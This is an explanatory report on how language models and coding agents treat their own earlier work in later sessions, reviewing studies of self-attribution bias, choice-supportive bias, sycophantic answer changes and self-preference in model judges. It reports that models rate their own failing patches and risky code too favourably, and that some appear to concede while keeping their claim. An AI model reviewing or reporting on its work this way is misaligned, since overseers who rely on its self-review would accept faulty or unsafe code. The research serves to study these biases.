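# How language models treat their own earlier work in later sessions

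## What it means for a model to defer to its own earlier work

A large language model produces text, including computer code, by continuing the text it receives. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. When an agent returns to a project, some of the text it receives is its own earlier output, and it may treat that output as settled when it ought to check it again. In an invented example, a coding agent writes a date-handling module for a booking site and leaves the note "time zones handled" in the project. Weeks later, in a new session, the user pastes in a bug report saying that a customer in Lisbon booked a call for 09:00 and got a confirmation for 10:00. The report contradicts the note, and the agent could test the module on a Lisbon booking in a few minutes. Instead it accepts the note, concludes that the fault must be in the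 email template, and spends the session rewriting the template.

"Defer" here describes the agent's behaviour, meaning what it leaves alone, what it checks and which explanations it never tries. The example holds whether or not anything like confidence causes that behaviour.

The example also doesn't show whether the agent would have done the same if a colleague had written the note, or whether it would have missed the bug with no note at all. And trusting the note may have been a sensible choice that happened to turn out badly.

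### Sessions, contexts and turns

A session is one continuous run of work with a model, and it ends when someone closes or clears its context. The context is all the text the model can read when it produces its next output. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the context includes the user's instructions, the files Claude has read, Claude's own responses and, according to Anthropic, material that never appears on the user's screen. The model has only this context and its weights, which are numbers set during training that an ordinary conversation does not change.

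Anthropic uses "session" to mean a saved conversation that the user can reopen later. Under the definition above, however, reopening it begins a later session, because the context closed in between.

A conversation reaches the model as a series of user turns, which hold what the person sent, and assistant turns, which hold the model's replies. The model keeps no private record of the exchange. Anthropic describes its programming interface as stateless by default, so the developer sends the full history with every request, and OpenAI likewise tells developers to include the model's previous output in the next input. Even within one session, then, a model reads its own earlier replies as text that someone has sent back to it. The sender also labels the turns, and Anthropic's guide allows developers to fill assistant turns with text that Claude never wrote. Another version of the guide calls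 such text "synthetic assistant messages".

The harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the software that supplies a model's tools, files, memory and instructions, so it determines most of what enters the context. Engineers design harnesses to compensate for the weaknesses of particular models. For example, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so the engineers made the harness reset the context. The same post warns that assumptions about a model's weaknesses become outdated as models improve. A result from one pairing of model and harness may therefore not hold for another.

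A model's context has a maximum size, and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that models recall information less accurately as the context grows. Many harnesses therefore use compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary so that work can continue.

### How earlier work reaches a later session

Resuming a transcript preserves the most information from the earlier session. According to Anthropic, when a user reopens a conversation in Claude Code, the harness restores the messages, tool calls and tool results, and usually continues on the same model. The agent in the example would have all of session one in its context, including the test runs and any doubts it wrote down. The code would still appear in assistant turns, but the "assistant" label only identifies a role. If the user reopens the conversation on a different model, the assistant turns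 will contain the previous model's replies instead of the new model's own.

Even a full transcript has gaps. Its tool results show files as they were at the time, and a colleague may have edited those files since. Many models also produce reasoning text before they answer, which is included in later input only if the software sends it back. OpenAI advises developers to return every output item, including encrypted reasoning. For models that support it, OpenAI also offers a setting that includes the available reasoning from earlier turns in the next input.

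A compacted summary contains much less. In Anthropic's programming interface, Claude writes a summary once the input passes a threshold, and later requests drop every message before that summary, according to Anthropic's *Compaction*. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a service that takes in a full context and returns a shorter one. Anthropic writes that Claude Code's summaries keep architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and discard redundant tool output. The harness then re-reads up to five recently modified files, but according to Anthropic it restores only the path of a file longer than 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). A user who reopens such a conversation later gets the last summary and whatever came after it.

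Summaries mostly lose the grounds for a conclusion. Suppose the agent tested the module only on winter dates, when Lisbon keeps the same time as UTC, the world's reference clock. A summary would likely keep "Time zones handled" and drop the detail about winter dates, which is the only one that explains the bug. Anthropic's engineers warn that aggressive compaction can remove subtle facts whose importance becomes clear only later. A summary can also obscure who made a decision. The line "The module stores times in UTC" could record the user's requirement or the model's guess.

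For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and counted seven ways of handling a full context. One agent does nothing and crashes. Aider overwrites old messages with a summary, while OpenHands keeps every event in storage and shortens only the view that the model receives. In Cline, the model can trigger a summary itself. Of the 13, only Gemini CLI checks its summaries, by running an extra turn in which the model looks for critical information that the summary left out.

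A memory file is a set of notes that an agent writes in one session and reads in a later one. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude can create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes memory formation as extracting what may prove useful from tool outputs, partial plans and self-evaluations, instead of storing the history word for word. So a memory file keeps conclusions, sometimes for months, but loses most of what led to them. A wrong conclusion can therefore remain in the file after the agent has lost the information it needed to notice the error.

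Whether a memory file shows who wrote it depends on the harness. Claude Code separates CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions from people, from "auto memory", which holds Claude's notes to itself. The harness adds the time of the last change to those notes so that Claude can tell how current a fact is. But a setup command has Claude draft the CLAUDE.md file, and the harness delivers that file's contents as a user message, so a sentence Claude wrote in one session can appear in the next as an instruction from the user. Rombaut found that Gemini CLI puts the model's notes under a heading that names Gemini as their source, while in Codex CLI one model extracts memories from past sessions and a second consolidates them. If a third model did the original work, it is hard to say which of the three should count as the notes' author.

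Five of the 13 agents that Rombaut examined keep no memory across sessions, and four of those exist mainly to run benchmarks. An experiment that uses one of these five without modifying it cannot show much about memory files.

The remaining route is the code or document itself. Anthropic's engineers, quoted by VentureBeat, wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", and part of their solution was to have the agent leave artifacts in the project for the next session. The file preserves the work exactly, and a later session can run it, which it couldn't do with a note. But the file leaves out the conversation, including what the user asked for, which alternatives the agent rejected, and which tests it never ran. The model usually isn't told who wrote the file either, unless the project's change history names the agent and the model happens to look there. The module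 enters the context as the output of a file-reading tool, just as a colleague's module would. When a researcher deliberately gives a new session the finished work without the conversation that produced it, this is called a fresh session.

An error can also appear twice without any earlier work reaching the later session, because a model given the same request again tends to make the same mistakes. If the user deleted everything from session one and asked again for a date module, the agent might forget summer time again. That would be repetition rather than deference, since the agent would have nothing to defer to. Agentless, one of the systems in Rombaut's sample, generates several patches independently from the same context and picks one by majority vote. An error that appears in most of those patches comes from the model or the prompt, because the model wrote each patch without seeing the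 others. Two other agents in the sample, SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover, can switch to a different model when they retry a failed task. That might help with a mistake the first model would keep making, but it isn't evidence of how a model treats its own past work.

### When relying on earlier work is reasonable

An agent that re-derived everything at the start of each session would get little done. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, lists the benefits of keeping it: the agent avoids repeating work, fits itself to a particular user or codebase, and adapts without retraining. Checking earlier work also takes time and uses up context, and if Anthropic is right about long contexts, this makes the agent less accurate.

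Suppose an agent's earlier work is wrong with probability *e*, acting on an error causes a loss of *L*, and a reliable check takes effort *c*, measured in the same units as *L*. Relying on the work without a check has an expected loss of *e* × *L*, while checking takes *c* whether or not the work is wrong. So the agent should check when *e* × *L* exceeds *c*.

Suppose a wrong time-zone module would waste 120 minutes of work, and a proper test takes 10 minutes. If *e*, the probability that the note is wrong, is 5%, the expected loss from relying on the note is 6 minutes, so the test is not worth running. If *e* is 30%, the expected loss is 36 minutes, and the test is worth running. The break-even point is 10/120, or about 8%. This assumes that the test catches every error. If it catches only half of them, the break-even point doubles to about 17%. The difference matters because a model's review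 of its own code is often the only check available.

New evidence changes *e*. Suppose the agent had good reason in session one to put the chance of an error at 5%. If a bug report like the customer's is about eight times as likely when the module is broken as when it works, the report raises the odds of an error from 1:19 to 8:19, and *e* to roughly 30%. The report isn't proof, since the customer may have set the wrong time zone on their phone. But relying on the note, which was sensible before the report, is now wasteful, even though the note hasn't changed.

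The fault, then, is trust that does not change when *e* does. This report calls that fault self-anchoring, which means keeping to one's own earlier output more closely than the current evidence warrants. A single bad outcome does not establish self-anchoring, because an agent that relies on its notes whenever *e* is 5% will be wrong one time in twenty even if relying on them was the right decision every time. More checking is not always better, since an agent that tests the module every session when *e* is 5% spends 10 minutes on each test to save an expected 6.

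Ding and colleagues describe how agents with persistent memory can fail to update their trust in stored items. A summary from months ago may override fresh evidence because the retrieval system ranks it higher, and agents rarely re-examine the origin and freshness of what they have stored. The survey describes any stored item by six properties, including provenance, which covers the source, the time and the transformations that produced the item. Under the rule, an agent would need this information to estimate *e*, and a bare "time zones handled" provides almost none of it.

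### Three comparisons

The doubts about the opening example (whether authorship mattered, whether the note mattered, whether trusting it was reasonable) each call for a different experiment.

To learn whether authorship matters, a researcher holds the content fixed and changes the apparent author. The researcher puts the date module in an assistant turn in one condition and the identical text in a user turn in another, then asks the model to judge it. This takes only a few lines of code, because the programming interfaces accept assistant turns that the model never wrote. The quality of the module cannot explain a difference in the verdicts. If the model judges the module more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own work, it shows self-attribution bias. However, a model may also be lenient towards code that the user claims to have written. A further condition that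 credits the module to a third person helps to separate this leniency from self-attribution bias.

It also matters who actually wrote the module. On-policy material comes from the model under test, and off-policy material comes from another model, a person or the researchers. Off-policy text in an assistant turn tests only the effect of labeling the text as the model's own. On-policy text also carries the model's style and habits, and an evaluator model may score its own text above comparable text from others even when nothing identifies the author, a tendency called self-preference.

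To test whether the earlier output had any influence, researchers compare runs that include it with runs that don't. Here, some runs get the bug report with the note and others get the report alone. If the agent misses the bug equally often in both, the note did no harm and the problem is in the model or the task. If it misses the bug more often with the note, the note influenced it. This comparison distinguishes deference from independently repeating a mistake, but it can't show that the effect is specific to the model's own work, because any confident note might have misled the agent, whoever wrote it. Researchers also differ in what they hide. A fresh session removes the conversation but leaves the code, while starting from an empty project removes both, so their results may differ.

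The remaining comparison keeps the earlier work the same and varies whether it still works. In one condition, the booking site sends times in the format the module expects. In the other, the site has switched formats since session one and the module now fails. The change has to leave some trace the agent could find, such as a failing test, or no agent could tell the two conditions apart. An agent that bases its trust on evidence will revise the module in the second condition and leave it alone in the first. Both conditions are necessary because an agent that always discarded its earlier work would get a perfect score if it were tested only on out-of-date work.

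Crossing all three comparisons gives six conditions rather than eight, because a hidden note has no apparent author. Few studies run all six. The opening example covers only one, in which the note is visible, wrong, and labelled as the model's own.

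## Experiments that change only whether the work appears to be the model's own

A language model has access to its earlier answer only through the text in its context. A researcher can therefore delete the answer, leave it in place or attribute it to someone else, and then ask the model the same question again. Researchers can't do this with people, because people remember having answered.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues studied when models change their answers. They asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a city, for instance whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees, and recorded its choice. In a second prompt, they repeated the exchange, added advice and asked for a final choice. They showed the model its first answer in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in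 the other half.

The prompt attributed the advice to another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% (chance) and 100%. This adviser was fictional, and the researchers chose whether its answer agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blanked out. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, went through 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions, which combined two ways of displaying the first answer, three kinds of advice and six accuracies.

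The researchers measured the model's confidence from its logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token, rather than by asking it how sure it was. They converted the logits for the two answer letters into probabilities, having first used 40,000 separate questions to rescale the scores so that answers given a confidence of 0.8 were right about 80% of the time.

Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias, a term psychologists use for people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it.

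Those two averages cover quite different situations. With blank advice, the model never changed a visible answer. When the answer was hidden, a "change" only meant that the second answer differed from a first one the model couldn't see. Going by the published averages, this happened in roughly one trial in eight, because the model picks its words partly at random and the second prompt is worded differently. Keeping the visible answer here does no harm, since a new answer would be no more likely to be right.

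The confidence scores are harder to justify. When the model saw its own answer, its confidence in that answer rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer gave no new information about the city. When the answer was hidden and the advice was blank, the model's confidence was almost exactly what it should have been.

The rule for checking earlier work shows why that matters. Under that rule, a ten-minute test of the booking site's time-zone module is worth running if the chance of an error is above about 8%. An agent that is 75% confident in the module should therefore run the test. If seeing its own code raises its confidence to 96%, the apparent chance of an error drops to 4%, and the test no longer seems worth running. Kumaran and colleagues didn't study agents, though, and it is an open question whether a coding agent uses anything like this confidence when it decides what to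 check.

### Copying, context and authorship

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma had just copied the letter it saw. They asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a question it always gets right, and in some trials replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials but its real answer in only 8.8%. A model that copied without reading the question would have kept both equally often.

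The model still let an obviously wrong answer stand about a quarter of the time. Some of those trials included advice in favour of the wrong number, which may explain many of these failures. Because the task is so easy, the result may not carry over to questions on which the model is unsure, where a visible answer could matter most.

Models may also favor an earlier answer, whoever wrote it, because they give more weight to text in the context than to latitudes they only partly remember from training. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and put 400 of them in the prompt with their latitudes, so that the facts and the earlier answer were both in the context. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. This gap was 16 points, compared with 19 in the main experiment, so most of the effect remained.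 The paper is inconsistent about whether the difference between the two gaps is significant.

Neither control involves a different author, so they can't show that ownership matters. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the original answer came from another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, and the difference was not significant. They conclude that the model sticks with an answer only if the answer is its own.

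This is the study's most direct evidence for a bias specific to the model's own work, but the prompt that attributed the answer to another model also said that model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt gave no such warning about the model's own answer, and such a warning is a reason to ignore an answer. Calling the accuracy unknown in both conditions would show whether the warning or the change of author removed the effect.

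### Why a model can keep its answer when left alone and drop it when challenged

When given opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B changed a hidden answer in 85.0% of trials and a visible one in 39.2%. The advice still had a large effect when the answer was visible, since the model made no changes when the advice was blank.

Some change is right, of course, because an adviser with 70% accuracy provides real evidence. Kumaran and colleagues calculated how much by comparing the model with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' rule. If the model's confidence in its first answer is *p* and an adviser with accuracy *a* disagrees, the ideal confidence afterwards is

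(1 − *a*)*p* / [(1 − *a*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*)].

For *p* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.7 this comes to about 0.63, so the ideal reasoner becomes less sure but keeps its answer. When Gemma's answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes, on average. A shift of that size would lower its confidence from 0.8 to about 0.37, and the model would switch answers. Supporting advice moved its confidence only 1.095 times as far as the rule prescribes.

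The formula also implies that a model should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's own confidence. If the adviser is 60% accurate, for example, the model should switch only when its confidence is below 0.6. Gemma 3 12B, again with the answer hidden, usually switched for that adviser when its confidence was below 0.92. The threshold was 0.96 for an adviser with 70% accuracy. It was still 0.77 for one with 50% accuracy, even though the prompt stated that 50% was chance.

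That seems inconsistent with the authorship experiment, in which an answer from a model of unknown accuracy had no influence. Perhaps the model mostly reacts to whichever answer the last message recommends. The experiments don't separate the effect of the messages' order from the effect of their content.

A model therefore becomes too confident when it can see its first answer, and loses too much confidence when it is contradicted. Only the first error occurs when nobody objects, so the model appears stubborn. If somebody does object, the result depends on which error is larger, and this varies between models. The table gives Kumaran and colleagues' figures for four of them. The first two columns of numbers show how often each model changed its answer after opposing advice, and the last two show how far its confidence in a visible first answer was above (+) or below (−) the ideal.

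| Model | Changed a hidden answer | Changed a visible answer | Confidence error, blank advice | Confidence error, opposing advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | +0.21 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | +0.14 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | +0.14 | −0.25 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | no logits | no logits |

In Gemma 3 27B the two errors almost cancel out, so its confidence after a challenge is about right. GPT-4o is the extreme case, changing a visible answer in 0.7% of trials with blank advice and 83.8% with opposing advice. Testing it under only one of these conditions would give a misleading picture of how readily it changes its answers.

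All four models came out by early 2025. The researchers ran o1-preview on only 150 questions per condition. A fifth model, from DeepSeek, changed its answer more often when the advice agreed with that answer than when the advice opposed it, so the researchers didn't analyse that model further.

Kumaran and colleagues tested only flat contradiction, with advice that explicitly gave the other answer, whereas the customer in Lisbon reported just a symptom. An agent that behaves like GPT-4o might keep a broken module after a report like that, but give up a working one because a colleague flatly says it is wrong.

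They suggest that models may overweight disagreement because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users that training on human preferences rewards. They also note that sycophancy can't fully explain the result, since a sycophantic model should overweight agreement too. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models also follow false claims from sources other than the user. When the user and another source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to adopt the one from whichever source the prompt presented as more trustworthy.

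Challenging a model is also an unreliable way to correct it. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), peers who all gave the wrong answer increased harmful changes much more than peers who all gave the right answer increased helpful ones. A model may also sound as if it is conceding while it keeps its original claim. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified 32,340 replies to users who disagreed with a model. The model kept its original claim in 65.0% of the replies and validated the user in 85.1%, so it must have done both in many of them.

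### Do models drop their own answers more easily than other people's?

Studies that vary only the apparent source of the work mostly suggest that models are less critical of work that appears to be their own. If they were more critical of it, protecting that work from needless revision would matter more than scrutinizing it.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, moral dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale. They measured each model's preferred position, then presented the dilemma again with a different position, which the prompt described as a previous answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. They report that positions presented as the model's own generally had more influence, and they attribute this to the possessive "your". Because the model had not preferred the position labeled as its own, the false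 label drew it away from the answer it would otherwise have given.

*Who Flips?* (2026) reports a similar effect for counterarguments, which can be more persuasive when the prompt presents them as the model's own earlier reasoning than when they are anonymous. In both studies, the model gives more weight to something labeled as its own, even if this makes it more likely to abandon its actual answer. That fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that the effect vanished when they named a different author.

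Moral dilemmas are a poor substitute for code because they have no correct answer to check against. In another of Wang and Koch's experiments, models accepted views close to their own more readily than distant ones. This pattern mostly did not appear on a small set of factual questions.

### Rating the same patch in different places

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation closer to that of a coding agent returning to its work. Models wrote patches (sets of edits to existing code) for issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source projects, and then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The project's own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that there would be many incorrect patches to catch.

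The conditions differed in where the patch appeared. In the baseline, a user message in a new context presented it as a proposed patch. In the previous-turn format, the patch appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating of "the above patch". In the same-turn format, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The previous-turn format is closest to a reopened conversation, because the old work is in the transcript under the assistant's label and the request to review it comes later.

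The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 after a previous turn and 0.89 in the same turn.

GPT-5 rated its patches less accurately when they appeared as its own work, because its marks rose more for failing patches than for working ones. Part of this difference may come from the scale, since a patch that already has a nine can hardly go higher. The cause doesn't matter to anyone who relies on the review, because a failing patch with a high mark is accepted either way.

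A baseline of 0.99 also means that GPT-5 could identify the bad patches almost perfectly in a new context, so it evidently had the ability to spot them but used it less well when they appeared in its own turn. It is less clear whether the loss would be as large for subtle bugs, which a model might miss in any context.

Self-preference can't explain the gap between the baseline and the previous-turn format. The patch and the evaluator are the same in both, so a preference for the patch's style would raise both ratings. A bug that GPT-5 is unable to detect can't explain the gap either, because GPT-5 would miss it in both cases.

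The paper reports testing ten models but lists eleven, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 among the newest. Every model showed the bias in some settings but not all. In the security tests, too, models generally rated risky code and actions as safer when these appeared to be their own.

### The label, the wording and the real author

Putting a patch in an assistant turn makes it appear to be the model's own work. This seems to have little effect on how well the model judges the patch unless the model did write it. The previous-turn and same-turn formats made GPT-5 worse at judging its own patches, but Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in both formats.

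That comparison changes the evaluator as well as the author, so Claude might just be less prone to the bias. Khullar and colleagues therefore also had models rate their own and each other's patches. The inflation occurred mostly when a model rated its own patches. The researchers infer that models recognise their own work in some way. They also warn that a developer who tests a code reviewer on a fixed collection of other people's patches, the usual method, could find no problem and then deploy a reviewer that is too lenient with its own patches.

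Simply telling a model who wrote the code had very little effect. The researchers asked each model, in a new context, to rate the risk of patches with security flaws. They told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

Khullar and colleagues' result may be compatible with Kumaran and colleagues', although the two appear to conflict. Khullar and colleagues added a claim of authorship to text in a user message, and it did not create the bias. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, one sentence attributing the answer to another author removed the bias, but the answer seems to have stayed in the model's own turn, since the published prompt changes only the later user message. A sentence might be able to cancel the effect of the assistant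 turn but not create that effect itself. Alternatively, the remark about unknown accuracy may have removed the bias. Wang and Koch's result is harder to reconcile with these, because the word "your" had an effect without any assistant turn. However, their experiment used questions of value and included no text that the model could have recognised as its own or someone else's.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that six open-weight models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's. They put a possible answer to a multiple-choice exam question in one of the two turns and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn by about 16 points out of 100 when measured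 from logits, 18 when the models gave a percentage, and 27 when they picked from phrases such as "somewhat high".

But they did this for all four options of each question, including those the model would never have picked. Most of the answers in the assistant's turn were therefore off-policy, meaning the model would not have chosen them, and the bias still appeared. In their multiple-choice test, Khullar and colleagues treat an equal rise across all options as ordinary anchoring on whatever the model sees, and count only an extra rise for the model's real choice as bias towards itself. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues pooled the options, so their averages can't show whether the model's real choice got an extra rise.

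The two studies may differ because one gives the model more text to recognise. A patch has many lines that show its author's habits, so a model may be able to tell that GPT-5's code isn't its own, regardless of the label. A single-letter answer has no style, so the label is the only sign of who wrote it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would be easy to do with answers of increasing length.

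The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) argues that the confidence a model reports reflects its commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is right. If so, some of the 27-point gap may reflect the model's commitment to an answer because it appears in its own turn, and not a change in how likely it considers that answer to be right. The model also writes out its ratings in Khullar and colleagues' study, but the AUROC shows that those ratings became less useful.

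No one appears to have published a rerun of Kumaran and colleagues' study or Khullar and colleagues' study on models released in 2026. The closest result on a newer model comes from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.2 and found the same pattern, with gaps of about 8, 11 and 22 points on the three measures. They recommend moving the model's answer into a user message before asking how confident it is, which costs nothing and needs no retraining.

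Khullar and colleagues also found some results in the opposite direction when they had models judge how harmful a set of essays was, changing only the apparent author. Seven of the ten models in their ranking were harsher on average when an essay appeared to be their own, by as much as 2.4 points for Gemma 3 27B. Claude 3.5 Haiku was more lenient by 0.7 points. None of the essays was on-policy (written by the model judging it), so this doesn't contradict the result for code, but it shows that an assistant label alone doesn't always make a model more lenient.

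An earlier answer can also affect how a model answers a different question about the same thing. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) put a Yes or a No in the model's own turn after a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and measured how it shifted the answer to a second question, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. He found such shifts in 22 open-weight models. An agent's verdict on one module could likewise influence its verdict on the next. Because the first answer is always in the model's turn, this design alone can't separate the effect of ownership from the effect of an earlier answer being present.

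### Longer reasoning and longer runs

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the risk of insecure patches, and found no consistent effect on the bias. In some cases the bias weakened with longer reasoning. They suggest that the extra text makes the patch seem less like something the model has just produced. They tested one model in one setting, so this is weak evidence about the reasoning models of 2026.

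Thinking longer might fail to help for another reason. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared models' immediate answers with their answers after full reasoning, and the reasoning often ended at the same wrong answer. That may be a repeated mistake rather than deference. But when Qwen3-8B had to choose between an answer from partway through its reasoning and its final one, on a set of multi-step reasoning problems, it chose the final one 97.7% of the time. It never chose the earlier answer when only that one was right.

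Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test agents over many turns or after compaction has shortened a long transcript. Their models wrote a patch in one step and rated it soon after. An agent that has spent six hours on a module has produced far more text in its own turns, and nobody knows whether that makes the bias stronger or weaker.

How the old work reaches the model should matter a great deal. A reopened conversation puts it back in assistant turns, where GPT-5 judged its own failing patches too generously. A project file arrives as tool output, which Khullar and colleagues didn't test. If models treat tool outputs like user messages, then an agent that opens its old time-zone module in a new session should judge the code about as accurately as it would a stranger's, even if the project history names the agent as the author. Self-attribution bias would then poorly explain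 the wasted session on the email template. The note "time zones handled" could still mislead the agent because it is stated confidently, just as a colleague's note could.

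## Reviewing one's own work in a fresh session

A fresh session removes everything that marks the work as the reviewer's own. This would be enough if the "assistant" label were the only problem. In Khullar and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 distinguished its working patches from its failing ones almost perfectly once they appeared in a new context.

A model reviewing its own work in a fresh session still has the same habits of style and gaps in knowledge as when it wrote the work. It might favour the work because the style matches its own, or miss a bug for the same reason that it wrote the bug.

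Most of the evidence comes from studies of self-preference, which are mainly about benchmarks where one model grades answers from many models. This grading still resembles a fresh-session review, because the evaluator reads unlabelled text in a new context.

### Recognition or familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examined whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarised news articles. Each model then saw pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and had to pick the better summary in one test and the one it had written in another. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

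The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, which raised the models' accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary wrongly labelled as theirs. On the other set, the swap made no clear difference.

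A reviewer, however, usually sees one piece of work with nothing to compare it to. When the models saw a single summary, all three were worse at recognising their own, and only GPT-4 did noticeably better than guessing. Even GPT-4 rarely identified a summary as its own, whether or not it had written it. If self-preference depends on recognition, it should therefore be much weaker in a fresh session.

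Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a cause that doesn't require recognition, namely that models favour text they find familiar. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token *i* after reading the tokens before it,

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ].

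A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions of the next token were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model's own text tends to have a low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by picking tokens to which it assigned high probability.

Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. Of six open models, four favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, and in four it made little difference whether the evaluator had written the answer itself. The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they couldn't test whether perplexity explained the bias in the model where it was strongest.

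If familiarity is the cause, a fresh session won't help much, since the text remains easy for the model to predict. A reviewer from the same developer's series of models would have a similar problem, because related models predict each other's text well.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with four families of open models and had no model judge its own text. Answers from the judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for answers from other families. Judges also supported their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than judges from other families supported the same answers. When the researchers accounted for how predictable the text was, the family effect shrank by 61%. They caution that this doesn't establish cause, and they measured predictability only on the first 400 characters of each answer.

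A judge's preference for related models is easy to mismeasure. In this experiment Qwen produced the best answers, so a Qwen judge that favoured them may have been right. Comparing the Qwen judge's ratings of Qwen with its ratings of other families suggested a bias of 16 points, while the same calculation showed no bias for Yi, the weakest family. When Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges' ratings of the same family's answers, the estimated bias was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi.

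An earlier study that also tried to separate bias from quality, *Play Favorites* (2025), found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own text, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. It found no preference among Llama or Mistral models for other models in their family. Awuni and colleagues did find such a preference in Llama, but at 3.4 points it was the smallest of the four.

### Passing one's own failures

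A model that prefers its own answer may be right to do so. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested when this preference is justified, using tasks with checkable answers (maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs). Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Qwen2.5-72B performed best. In maths comparisons where exactly one answer was right, it was correct 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Stronger models generally made fewer errors, but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

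The 86% matters more for a reviewer, because a review can only help when the work contains an error. But the figure may have nothing to do with authorship. A model that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, and it might have preferred a wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same problem. They then calculated

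Δ = (support for the judge's own wrong answer) − (support for another model's wrong answer),

where the competing answer is the same in both cases. Only Δ counts as self-preference, because the judge is equally out of its depth both times.

They applied this control to four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference the original methods measured remained. On the news summaries the effect reversed, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supporting their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior summaries. On short programs, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own failing code 38.7% support on average, of which 9.0 points remained after the control. None remained for the smallest Qwen and Llama models in that test.

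Missed errors do the same damage whether the reviewer is biased toward its own code or unable to solve the problem, but the remedies differ. Hiding who wrote the code can't help a reviewer that is unable to solve the problem. That reviewer needs a test it can run, or a more capable reviewer should take over.

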